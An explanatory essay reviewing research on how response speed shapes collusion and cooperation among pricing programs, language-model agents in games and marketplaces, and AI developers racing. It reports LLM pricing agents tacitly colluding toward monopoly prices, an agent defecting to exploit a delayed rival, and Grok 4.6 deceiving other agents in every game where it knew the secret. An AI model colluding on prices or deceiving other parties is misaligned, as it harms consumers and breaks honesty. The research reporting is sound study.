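Prices can still rise when both sellers use programs, as long as the programs follow fixed rules. Retailers usually change a pricing rule less often than the program changes prices, so the rule is a short-term commitment. Suppose both programs charge 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.5, and each seller earns 1.5, which is the highest joint profit possible in this market. A seller that cut its price to 1.2 would earn 1.56 if its rival stayed at 1.5. But the rival's program would drop its price to 1.4, and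 the first seller would earn only 1.44.

The rule responds only to the rival's current price, and a regulator who didn't know the demand for the product would struggle to tell it from ordinary competition. Simple rules like this can support almost any pair of prices, so the model doesn't predict which pair sellers will reach. Brown and MacKay expect high prices to be more common, partly because rules that raise and lower a seller's price with its rival's lead to high prices. In their simulations, sellers that experimented with such rules mostly ended up charging more than the competitive price.

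Brown and MacKay fit a model in which the five retailers set prices at different speeds. They estimate that prices were 5.2% higher on average, and profits 9.6% higher, than if all five had set prices simultaneously. If the same held for all of these retailers' online sales of personal care products, consumers would lose about $300 million a year. These figures are rough because Brown and MacKay had to estimate market shares from Google searches.

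In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay let the fast seller commit to a rule over many periods. That seller can then push prices up by itself, even if its rival cares only about today's profit, and can earn more than it would under full collusion. As in a commitment race, a seller gains by binding itself while others can still adapt. In simulations, rivals that learned from experience soon raised their prices too.

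### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

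Stations that adopted the software might have earned higher profits anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A brand's national decision is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 9% for stations with local competitors, and found none for those without. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.

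If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The result for two stations also fits poorly with the idea that a difference in speed is enough to raise prices, since one station adopting the software should then have raised prices at both. Brown and MacKay suggest that the petrol stations' programs were either colluding or both following fixed rules, but which of these happened can't be determined from the margins alone.

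### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The firms in these markets may have chosen rules that kept prices high. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that programs could also arrive at high prices without such instructions. Their programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, tracks how profitable each was in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. Two such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts for several periods, with the punishment fading over time. Klein (2021) found that Q-learning programs could also learn to collude when they took turns setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether language models could also arrive at high prices without being told to.

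Many economists doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them. But language models come already trained, and firms are beginning to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace as examples.

In one experiment, two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, but they saw each other's past prices and kept notes from round to round. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

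Prices averaged 1.69 when the instructions also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were even higher when the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit, and profits came close to monopoly levels. Both sets of instructions look harmless, and agents given either one already had the information that lower prices sell more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions, and prices averaged 1.79.

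To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about 0.04 higher than in the original run. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans in the agents' notes therefore affected their prices, but this effect explains only a small part of the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

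The agents punished price cuts only mildly. Even with the profit-focused instructions, if one agent lowered its price by ten cents, the other typically lowered its own by about one cent in the next round. When agents with different instructions competed, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. This suggests that fear of a price war kept prices high more than any real risk of one. Agents told to prefer early profits to later ones charged almost the same as before, although agents that calculated exactly would have become more willing to undercut.

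All this makes the results a weaker guide to real markets, where a firm could switch to instructions that earned it more at its rival's expense. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents usually weaken tacit collusion. Two patient agents kept prices high, but prices fell when one of them was made different. Differences in model size could have the opposite effect, because the smaller model sometimes followed the larger one's high price. The choice of model also matters a lot, since pairs of patient agents raised prices by 57% with GPT-5-mini and by 22% with DeepSeek-R1.

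Other settings give agents more ways to avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the products between themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents colluded by communicating with each other.

The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments set their prices at the same time, once per round. The experiments show that language models can end up charging high prices, but not whether reacting faster makes high prices more likely.

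### When faster moves make cooperation harder

A shop's program can usually read a rival's price on the rival's website, but it may not see private discounts. Producers of chemicals or metals often know only the market price, not how much each rival sells. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that when firms can't observe their rivals' actions directly, being able to act more often can make collusion impossible.

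In the model, two firms produce the same good and agree to keep output low. The market price falls when either firm produces more, but it also moves at random. The firms therefore have to choose how low the price must fall before they treat it as evidence of cheating and start a price war. Sometimes the price falls that far by chance, and they start a price war although neither has cheated.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the time between decisions matters. Suppose each firm earns 2 a day more by holding back than by competing, a firm that cheats earns another 1 a day, and a price war costs each firm 20. A full day of cheating lowers the average price by as much as chance typically moves it. After each decision, the firms look at the latest average price and start a price war just often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

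| Time between decisions | Effect of cheating compared with random variation | Average time between mistaken wars | Gain from holding back in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 100% | 215 days | 430 |
| An hour | 20% | 17 days | 34 |
| A minute | 2.6% | 2 days | 4 |

Collusion works best when the firms decide neither too often nor too rarely. If they decide once a minute, they gain 4 from cooperating before they lose 20 in a price war started by mistake, so they would do better to compete. If they could change their output only once a month, a firm would gain 30 by cheating, which is more than a price war would cost it.

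As periods get shorter, the total effect of cheating on the price signal shrinks in proportion to their length, but the random variation shrinks only with the square root of their length. A period a hundred times shorter therefore has a hundredth of the effect but a tenth of the noise. Firms gain less from cheating in each period, but cheating also becomes much harder to detect. More severe price wars do little to help because, although firms can start them less often, each war started by mistake costs more.

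Firms that make decisions every minute could not prevent cheating by checking for it only once a day, because they would watch the price in the meantime. If the price was high at noon, a firm would know that a price war was unlikely and could safely produce more that afternoon. If it was low, each firm would rely partly on the other to cut output and prevent a war. Expecting this, both would produce too much from the start.

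The firms also can't solve the problem by making the cheater compensate the other firm, because the price depends only on their total output and doesn't show which of them cheated. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion fails even with payments between the firms, provided that information arrives continuously and the firms can respond to it quickly.

The effect of frequent moves on cooperation depends on the kind of information players receive. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, who first showed in 1991 that frequent moves can hurt cooperation, studied news that arrives as occasional events. If cheating makes bad events such as complaints more common, players can punish after each one and sustain some cooperation. If cheating instead makes good events such as successes less common, players have to punish when nothing happens. But in a very short period usually nothing happens anyway, so players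 learn almost nothing about whether anyone cheated, and cooperation fails.

In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the idea in a laboratory game with noisy prices, varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. Being able to respond sooner no longer helped the players collude.

A cartel of companies that produced lysine, an amino acid, had a similar problem. They first agreed on a target price, but when prices fell they could only accuse each other of selling too much. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures once a month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures were slower than watching the market price, but they showed which companies had cheated.

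## Language-model agents with delayed responses

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) directly varied the agents' reaction lag, which Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments did not. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds of simulated time, and each chose every second whether to cooperate or defect. After a fixed delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds, a server applied each choice and showed it to the other agent.

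Each agent earned 3 points a second while both cooperated and 1 while both defected, and a lone defector earned 5. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts described the delay and gave them one goal, to maximise their own reward, without suggesting that they exploit slow answers. Before each choice, the model had to guess the other agent's personality and predict the consequences of cooperating or defecting.

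The researchers ran ten games at each delay and counted only the last 20 seconds of each. With both models, mutual cooperation was most common without a delay, dropped substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell, and mutual defection hardly changed.

Moderate delays therefore probably reduce the agents' combined payoff less than the drop in mutual cooperation suggests. If a lone cooperator earns nothing, as is usual in this game, the pair earns 5 points a second when one agent exploits the other, compared with 6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect.

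### Temptation and echoes

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects of delay. One is the temptation to defect, which also reduced cooperation in the human experiments. A defector who earns 2 extra points a second gains 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second delay.

In one game with a five-second delay, an agent noted that the other agent had not retaliated, took this as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and defected. The researchers see this as exploiting the delay. The agent may also have mistaken slow communication for forgiveness, even though its prompt mentioned the delay.

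The other effect comes from retaliation. The agents mostly played something close to tit for tat, copying what the other had done, and often went back to cooperating soon after a defection. Suppose two agents copy each other exactly and one defects for a single second. If each copied move takes effect one second later, the two take turns defecting, so one exploits the other in every remaining second. If it takes effect 20 seconds later, an agent defects in only one second out of every 20. Claude Sonnet 4's games are consistent with this. Exploitation and mutual defection came in unbroken stretches without a delay, but were scattered with a 20-second delay.

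The researchers tested the explanation by simulating two simple programs. Each second, a program plays tit for tat with probability *p*. Otherwise, it defects with probability *αD*, where *D* is the delay in seconds. The simulations largely reproduced the pattern when *p* was 0.8 or 0.9 and *α* was 0.1 or 0.2.

Take *p* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, and suppose both programs start by cooperating. With a ten-second delay, a program always defects when it isn't copying, so 10% of its early choices are defections. These take effect between seconds 10 and 20. In the next ten seconds it copies nine tenths of the other's defections and adds its own, which gives 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. The share of defections then rises to 27%, 34% and finally 41%. With a 20-second delay there is time for only two of these steps, so the share stops at 19%.

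The same calculation gives these rates of mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds:

| Delay | 60-second game | Five-minute game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | under 1% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | 2% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | 5% |

In the simple model, cooperation recovers at long delays largely because the game ends before defection has time to spread. A 20-second delay corresponds to an inertia of one third. If the language models behave like these programs, a longer game would remove most of the recovery.

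### How far the result reaches

Both agents always had the same personality. On scales from −1 to 1, the researchers set agreeableness and neuroticism to 1 and conscientiousness to −1. They credit the high agreeableness for the agents' quick returns to cooperation, so less agreeable agents might have stuck with mutual defection, and the recovery might not have appeared.

Ten games per delay is also a small enough sample that one or two long conflicts can shift the average a lot. Two models from different companies showed the same pattern, which gives the result some support.

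Another possible cause is the agents' memory, which covered only the changes of the last 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had dropped out of this history by the time any retaliation took effect, so the retaliation could look unprovoked. This may have changed how the agents behaved at that delay, one of the two where cooperation recovered.

The researchers used only one payoff table, although payoffs had a large effect on how people with slow reactions played. They also gave both agents the same delay, but in the road junction that motivates their work, messages take 1 millisecond between one pair of machines and 50 between another. If one agent's choices took effect at once and the other's after ten seconds, the fast agent could gain 20 points by defecting and the slow one hardly anything. The fast agent should therefore be the first to stop cooperating, but nobody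 has tested this with these agents.

Finally, the delay was simulated. The game's clock waited for each model to make its choice, so the models' own latency played no part.

### Waiting before responding

In theory, cooperation can survive long delays. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, studied games in which news of each move arrives after a lag that may vary, so a player doesn't know whether the other has seen a move yet. In the paper's solution, all players wait to respond until the news has almost certainly reached everyone.

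Suppose news never takes more than five rounds to arrive. The players treat the game as six separate games, or threads, playing one in rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on, another in rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on. By round 7 everybody knows what happened in round 1, so there is no lag within a thread. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome in equilibrium without the lag, they can also sustain it with the lag, though they may need more patience.

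With the payoffs in the language-model experiment, a longer lag means the game must be likely to last longer for cooperation to pay. Suppose a player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again. Without a lag, cooperating pays if the chance of another round is at least 50%. With six threads, the chance that the game lasts another six rounds has to be at least 50%, which means about an 89% chance of continuing after each round. With a lag of up to 20 rounds and 21 threads, that chance has to be about 97%. The game must then last about 31 rounds on average, compared with two when there is no lag.

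Two programs that copy each other with a delay are already playing in separate threads, because each choice responds to one made a full delay earlier. A slip therefore comes back only rarely when the delay is long. In the simple model, cooperation breaks down because the programs keep adding new defections, and waiting longer does not prevent this.

The theorem also requires that the game has no known last round and that players can tell which round each piece of news refers to. The timestamps in the language-model experiment would allow the latter. If lags have no upper limit, the proof for two players requires that news is nearly always accurate and rarely gets lost. For games with more players and less reliable signals, Fudenberg and colleagues also let players send each other quick messages.

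*Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the basic result to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) adapts the threads to games in which moves change the situation. Players must then schedule the threads more carefully, because the situation may change before the news arrives. All these results show that cooperation is possible, but they don't predict that agents will find it.

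### When the game does not wait

In ROAR, the shooting game built by Wang and colleagues, an agent stands still until its model answers, while everything around it keeps moving. On the cooperative level, four agents running the same model collect coins while gun turrets shoot at them. On the competitive level, four agents running different models fight to be the last survivor. The researchers compared a version that pauses until the models answer with one that advances every 40 milliseconds. Scores range from 0 to 1.

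| Model | Median response time | Cooperative score, paused and live | Competitive score, paused and live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 seconds | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31, 0.02 | 0.54, 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.1 seconds | 0.06, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 seconds | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.11 |

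Cooperative scores collapsed. In competition, the strong models lost part of their lead and the weak ones gained a little, though not by playing better. In a separate test with other opponents, the score of a program that moved at random also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12, because its opponents got worse.

Here, "cooperative" means that all four agents share one score. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, none of them can gain by defecting, so a low score isn't evidence about their willingness to cooperate. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the collapse to the difficulty of coordinating in time. But Gemini's score also fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when it collected coins alone, so most of the collapse probably comes from playing too slowly.

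A delivery game in *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Two copies of GPT-5.5 worked as a team, and their score fell from 0.37 to 0.05 when their thinking time counted against the match clock. They made 14 moves instead of 84, but their score per move fell by only about a quarter.

Better coordination can take time. When Wang and colleagues let a single Gemini model control all four agents, the team did better in the paused game. But each decision took 4.9 seconds instead of 3.2, and central control brought little or no benefit in the 40-millisecond version.

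### When one agent is faster

Fast and slow models can also differ in skill, so Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of speed by slowing down a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Its opponents were simple scripted bots that reacted almost instantly. As the model's median response time rose from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, its competitive score fell from 0.38 to 0.16, and the average number of opponents it defeated per match fell from 0.63 to zero. This is good evidence that being slower than one's rivals hurts performance in a shooting game, where an agent that reacts late has often already been hit.

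Extra speed stops helping an agent when it comes with much worse decisions or when the contest is too slow for it to matter. The fighting game in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* carries out only about one action every 200 milliseconds. A model that answered in 195 milliseconds had the best rating there, and a smaller one that answered in 142 did worse because its decisions were poorer and its extra speed gave it no advantage. In the paper's trading simulation, which gives faster agents better prices, a large model that took 713 milliseconds made money while a smaller one that took 386 lost money, though the data covered only two stocks on one day.

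GPT-5.5 also won a head-to-head version of the delivery game against Claude Opus 4.6, although it took about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals took 4 to 7. Its record fell from ten wins in ten games to five wins, three losses and two draws when thinking time counted. But Lin and colleagues note that both sides faced the same delay, so the result hardly tests unequal speeds.

An agent can do some of its thinking before a contest. Between games, Pan and colleagues had the slow GPT-6.1-sol study the failures of Jev, a fast decision model, and write instructions for it. Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 when it played live by itself. An agent that wants to deter defection could likewise decide beforehand how to respond to it. Its reaction lag would then depend on how fast it notices a defection and carries out the plan, which usually takes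 far less time than reasoning from scratch.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing real, unequal speeds among agents with mixed motives. Four agents running different models talk for 35 seconds, then have 35 more to vote for one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, or 1 point each to two agents that share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, a "death room", loses a point, and only one agent knows which room that is. Votes are final and public.

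Speed gave agents no consistent advantage in this game, although it helps sellers when buying agents take the first offer they get. The fastest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, responded in 2.4 seconds and typically had 13 turns per game, while the slowest, Grok 4.6, took 8.7 seconds and had four. Among agents that didn't know the secret, the fastest model entered the death room in 33% of its games, the second fastest in 25% and the slowest in 39%. Agents that knew the secret got a food room to themselves in 86% to 100% of games, with no link to speed.

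The rules may have protected slow agents, because the game accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline. The models also differed in much more than speed. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of the games in which it knew the secret, and Grok 4.6 in all of them. Casey and colleagues point out that separating the effects of speed from those of such dispositions would require comparing the same model's fast and slow games.

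## A simulated marketplace where the first offer wins

Being fast decided most sales in a simulated market built at Microsoft, though it gave agents no consistent advantage in the room-choosing game. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents shop for invented customers and sell for invented businesses. When several businesses made offers, the customer's agent usually bought from whichever answered first.

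### How the market works

A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent then goes through four steps:

1. It searches the market and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or seating.
3. It receives replies and order proposals, which list items and prices.
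4. It pays for one of the proposals.

The researchers set up one market for Mexican restaurants and one for building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

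Bansal and colleagues measured success by consumer welfare, the value of what customers got minus what they paid. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the items cost $15 on average, a suitable meal for $13 adds $17 to welfare, while a $13 meal without the required outdoor seating reduces it by $13.

Agents that started with the three best matches did well, and the strongest came close to the highest possible welfare. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents wrote to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor proposals because those proposals came early.

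### Listed first or answering first

The researchers tested two kinds of order. To test position in the search results, they used three identical businesses and changed only their places. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each place about equally often. The small open model Qwen3-4B favoured the business listed third.

For order of arrival, they recorded whether agents accepted the first, second or third proposal they received. They mention identical businesses only when describing the list test, but they compare the results with random choice, which makes sense only if the proposals were equally good too. A blog post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives these shares:

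| Customer's agent | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14B, accepted no proposals, and it often failed to complete a payment in the other experiments too. The weakest preference for the first proposal was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

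Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the figure is rough. In their table, the first proposal was chosen 12 to 14 times as often as the third with three of the models, and 4.5 times as often with GPT-4.1. The other two models never chose the third proposal, so the ratio has no finite value for them. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 choices, and a single extra sale for the third business could halve the ratio. Still, if the order made no difference, the first proposal would win 12 or more of 15 choices less than once in 3,000 sets of 15.

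A more serious limitation is that the three proposals were equally good, so taking the first one did not leave the customer worse off. In a talk about *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal said that speed beats quality in such a market, but this test did not compare a fast, poor offer with a slow, good one. Bansal's conclusion therefore depends on why the agents chose the first proposal. Microsoft reports that they accepted it without waiting for others, and an agent that has already paid can't take a better offer that arrives later.

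A stronger test would make the first offer gradually worse. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) used a similar method to test sales claims such as "recommended by audio experts", raising the price of the product with the claim until agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six kinds of claim or wording won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, a first proposal that wins 93% of the time could have a small or large advantage.

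### A prize created by the buyer

On a stock exchange, the fastest program gets the underpriced share because there is only one. In the simulated market, a restaurant that answers second could still serve the customer, and it loses the sale only because the customer's agent has already paid another restaurant. Bansal and colleagues call the agent's behavior satisficing, or taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best.

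Making all the businesses faster would not remove this prize, because one reply would still come first. Faster buyers, however, could make the businesses race harder. Agents in this market have to fetch their messages, so a buyer that checks every ten seconds sees all the proposals that have arrived since its last check. A lead of a tenth of a second would then put two proposals in different checks only about one time in a hundred. If the buyer checked every tenth of a second, the same lead would do so every time.

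The race can also draw money away from better offers. Suppose two equally fast restaurants compete for 100 orders. A meal costs $10 to make and both charge $15, the most customers will pay, so each gets 50 orders and earns $250. One of them can cut its price to $13 or spend $100 on a system that always answers first.

| The restaurant's choice | Profit if 10 of the 100 agents compare offers | Profit if all 100 compare |
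|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $250 | $250 |
| Cut the price to $13 | $165 | $300 |
| Answer first | $375 | $150 |

If 90 of the 100 agents take the first offer, the faster restaurant gets all 90 of their orders and half of the other ten. A lower price wins only the ten agents that compare offers, and the restaurant earns $2 less on every meal. Cutting the price is the best choice only when at least 67 agents compare offers.

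The other restaurant then has to follow, and each ends up with $150 whether they compete on speed or price. But when they compete on speed, they spend $200 on equipment that customers would have saved through lower prices, and customers still pay $15. Without the $15 limit, the restaurants could probably also charge more, since most agents would never see a cheaper offer.

### Do newer models still stop early?

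Most audits of shopping agents in 2026 show all the options at once, so they test the effect of list position, not order of arrival. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small open models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the hotels offered, though some still favoured one position.

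This is weak evidence that newer models would wait for a second offer. PriceBench puts both hotels in the prompt, so a model can't book one before the other appears. In Bansal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no strong preference for any position in a list but still took the first proposal to arrive. Kireyev notes that PriceBench doesn't test agents that use tools over several turns.

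The effects of list position also vary too much to explain a preference that all the buying models shared:

- Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that three models all favoured the top row of a product page but preferred different columns. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash had switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.
- In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), OpenAI's models and DeepSeek chose the first of two neutral tool listings 80% to 97% of the time, and Claude only 21%. Order mattered most when the listings gave the agent nothing to decide by, which is also the case with identical proposals.
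- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most language models had little position bias in randomly ordered lists, and that people had more.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that searched for documents with agents that received all the evidence at the start. The searching agents' answers appeared to depend more on which document came first.

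*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on early stopping in newer models, using nine simulated online marketplaces. In one test, moving an inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the results increased the number of agents that looked at it from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number that bought it from none to 48.

Newer models and longer reasoning led to better purchases. In a simulated general store that used eight common sales tactics, including sponsored placements and hidden charges, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort. At the same setting, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90% of the time.

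But GPT-5.6 Sol did not repeat its success in a much larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Even with high reasoning effort, it never bought the best product in 50 attempts, and it stopped on the first page every time. With the sales tactics switched off, it succeeded 90% of the time.

Neither Li and colleagues nor the other audits varied which seller answered first. But an agent that stops at page 1 of 88 behaves much like one that buys before the second proposal arrives, so first-proposal bias could well persist in some newer models. The improvement with reasoning effort suggests that the bias may be weaker.

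### Getting agents to compare

One remedy is for the agent to wait a fixed time before buying. If it waits ten seconds, a business that answers after nine seconds has the same chance as a business that answers after one, and can use the extra time to work out a better offer. The marketplace could enforce the wait by holding all proposals and delivering them together, much as a batch auction does with orders on a stock exchange.

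Alternatively, an agent could wait for a minimum number of offers before choosing. A few may be enough. If prices are spread evenly between $10 and $16, the first offer costs $13 on average, the cheaper of two costs $12 and the cheapest of three costs $11.50. Going from nine offers to ten saves only about five cents. However, if the minimum were three, businesses would still race to be among the first three, and one business could fill all three places by using several agents. The customer's agent would also need a time limit in case fewer than three businesses reply.

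More offers do not help an agent that compares them badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses when it had 100 search results, yet Microsoft reports that welfare fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. So waiting briefly for offers from a few well-chosen businesses looks more promising than waiting a long time for many offers.

None of these studies tested whether a waiting rule reduces first-proposal bias. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a market in which four merchants bid at the same time and the customer takes the best offer, so answering first gives no advantage. But the benchmark measures how well agents set prices and does not compare this design with one that rewards speed.

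Li and colleagues did test a remedy for stopping too early in a list. Before paying, an agent could use a checking tool, which asked it to show that it had searched enough and that no missing fact could change its choice. A second addition made the agent write down the customer's requirements before it began. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in the large store:

| Version of the agent | Bought the best product |
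|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0% |
| Instructions to search widely and check before buying | 13% |
| Written requirements only | 7% |
| Checking tool only | 67% |
| Checking tool and written requirements | 80% |

Instructions alone had little effect, even though agents that received them took almost as long as those with both additions. Allouah and colleagues similarly found that telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference. This suggests that requiring agents to wait would work better than advising them to be patient.

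Together, the two additions made the agent take 2.6 times as long as usual. The test covered only five shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. The additions also depended on a capable model. With both of them, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded only 4% of the time in the smaller store, and 23% after special training.

A buyer can start comparing offers without anyone else's agreement, whereas a single trader cannot end the speed race on a stock exchange. The first agents to compare offers would end up with the better of those already available. In the restaurant example, though, sellers would not cut their prices until about two thirds of agents compared offers.

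Sellers might respond by making offers that expire after a second, so a marketplace would probably have to keep every offer open until the wait was over. This would not help if only one table was left, because an agent that booked at once could get it before a patient agent did.

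## AI developers racing to deploy

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Their second paper of the year, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), starts from later support for a slowdown. In September, Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to back work on the tools a slowdown would need.

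An AI company's delay in reacting to a rival is mostly the time it takes to find out what the rival has done. The company may need months to learn that a rival has sped up its research or kept a promise to stop, whereas a shop's program can detect a rival's price cut within a minute.

Early models of AI races left out this lag. In the best known, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, developers decide only once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first gives them an incentive to give up too much. They can't respond when a rival slows down.

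### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, which each can do only once. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

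Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it earns its current profit π forever, which is worth π/*r* at a discount rate of *r*. Suppose it continues for a short time *h* instead. Its profit grows at a rate *m*, and disaster strikes at a rate λ, known as the hazard. The gain from continuing is then about:

(π/*r*)(*m* − λ)*h*

The firm should keep developing as long as *m* is greater than λ. For example, it continues if another month would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. Neither its patience nor the harm a disaster would do to others affects this choice.

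Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival stopped. Past that point, the first firm to stop knows that the other will see it and have no reason to continue. They also prove that at least one firm goes as far as it would have against a rival that never started.

These limits can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, if a unit of time is a year, better technology raises a firm's profit by 30% a year. A firm that is level with its rival gains another 50% a year by taking market share. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year.

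| | Development ends after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cannot take each other's market share | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Firms compete for market share: lower limit | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Firms compete for market share: upper limit | 3.5 years | 78% |

If one firm's role is to stop first, it waits until the upper limit, when both firms stop. With perfect information, the race ends, but only after a disaster has become more likely than not. A higher hazard would make both limits come earlier.

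### The wish to stop second

When detection is slower, a firm that stops first loses profits for longer to a rival that keeps improving, and the risk of disaster continues until the rival learns of the stop. A rival that hasn't heard of a stop can't tell whether the other firm is still racing or the news hasn't arrived.

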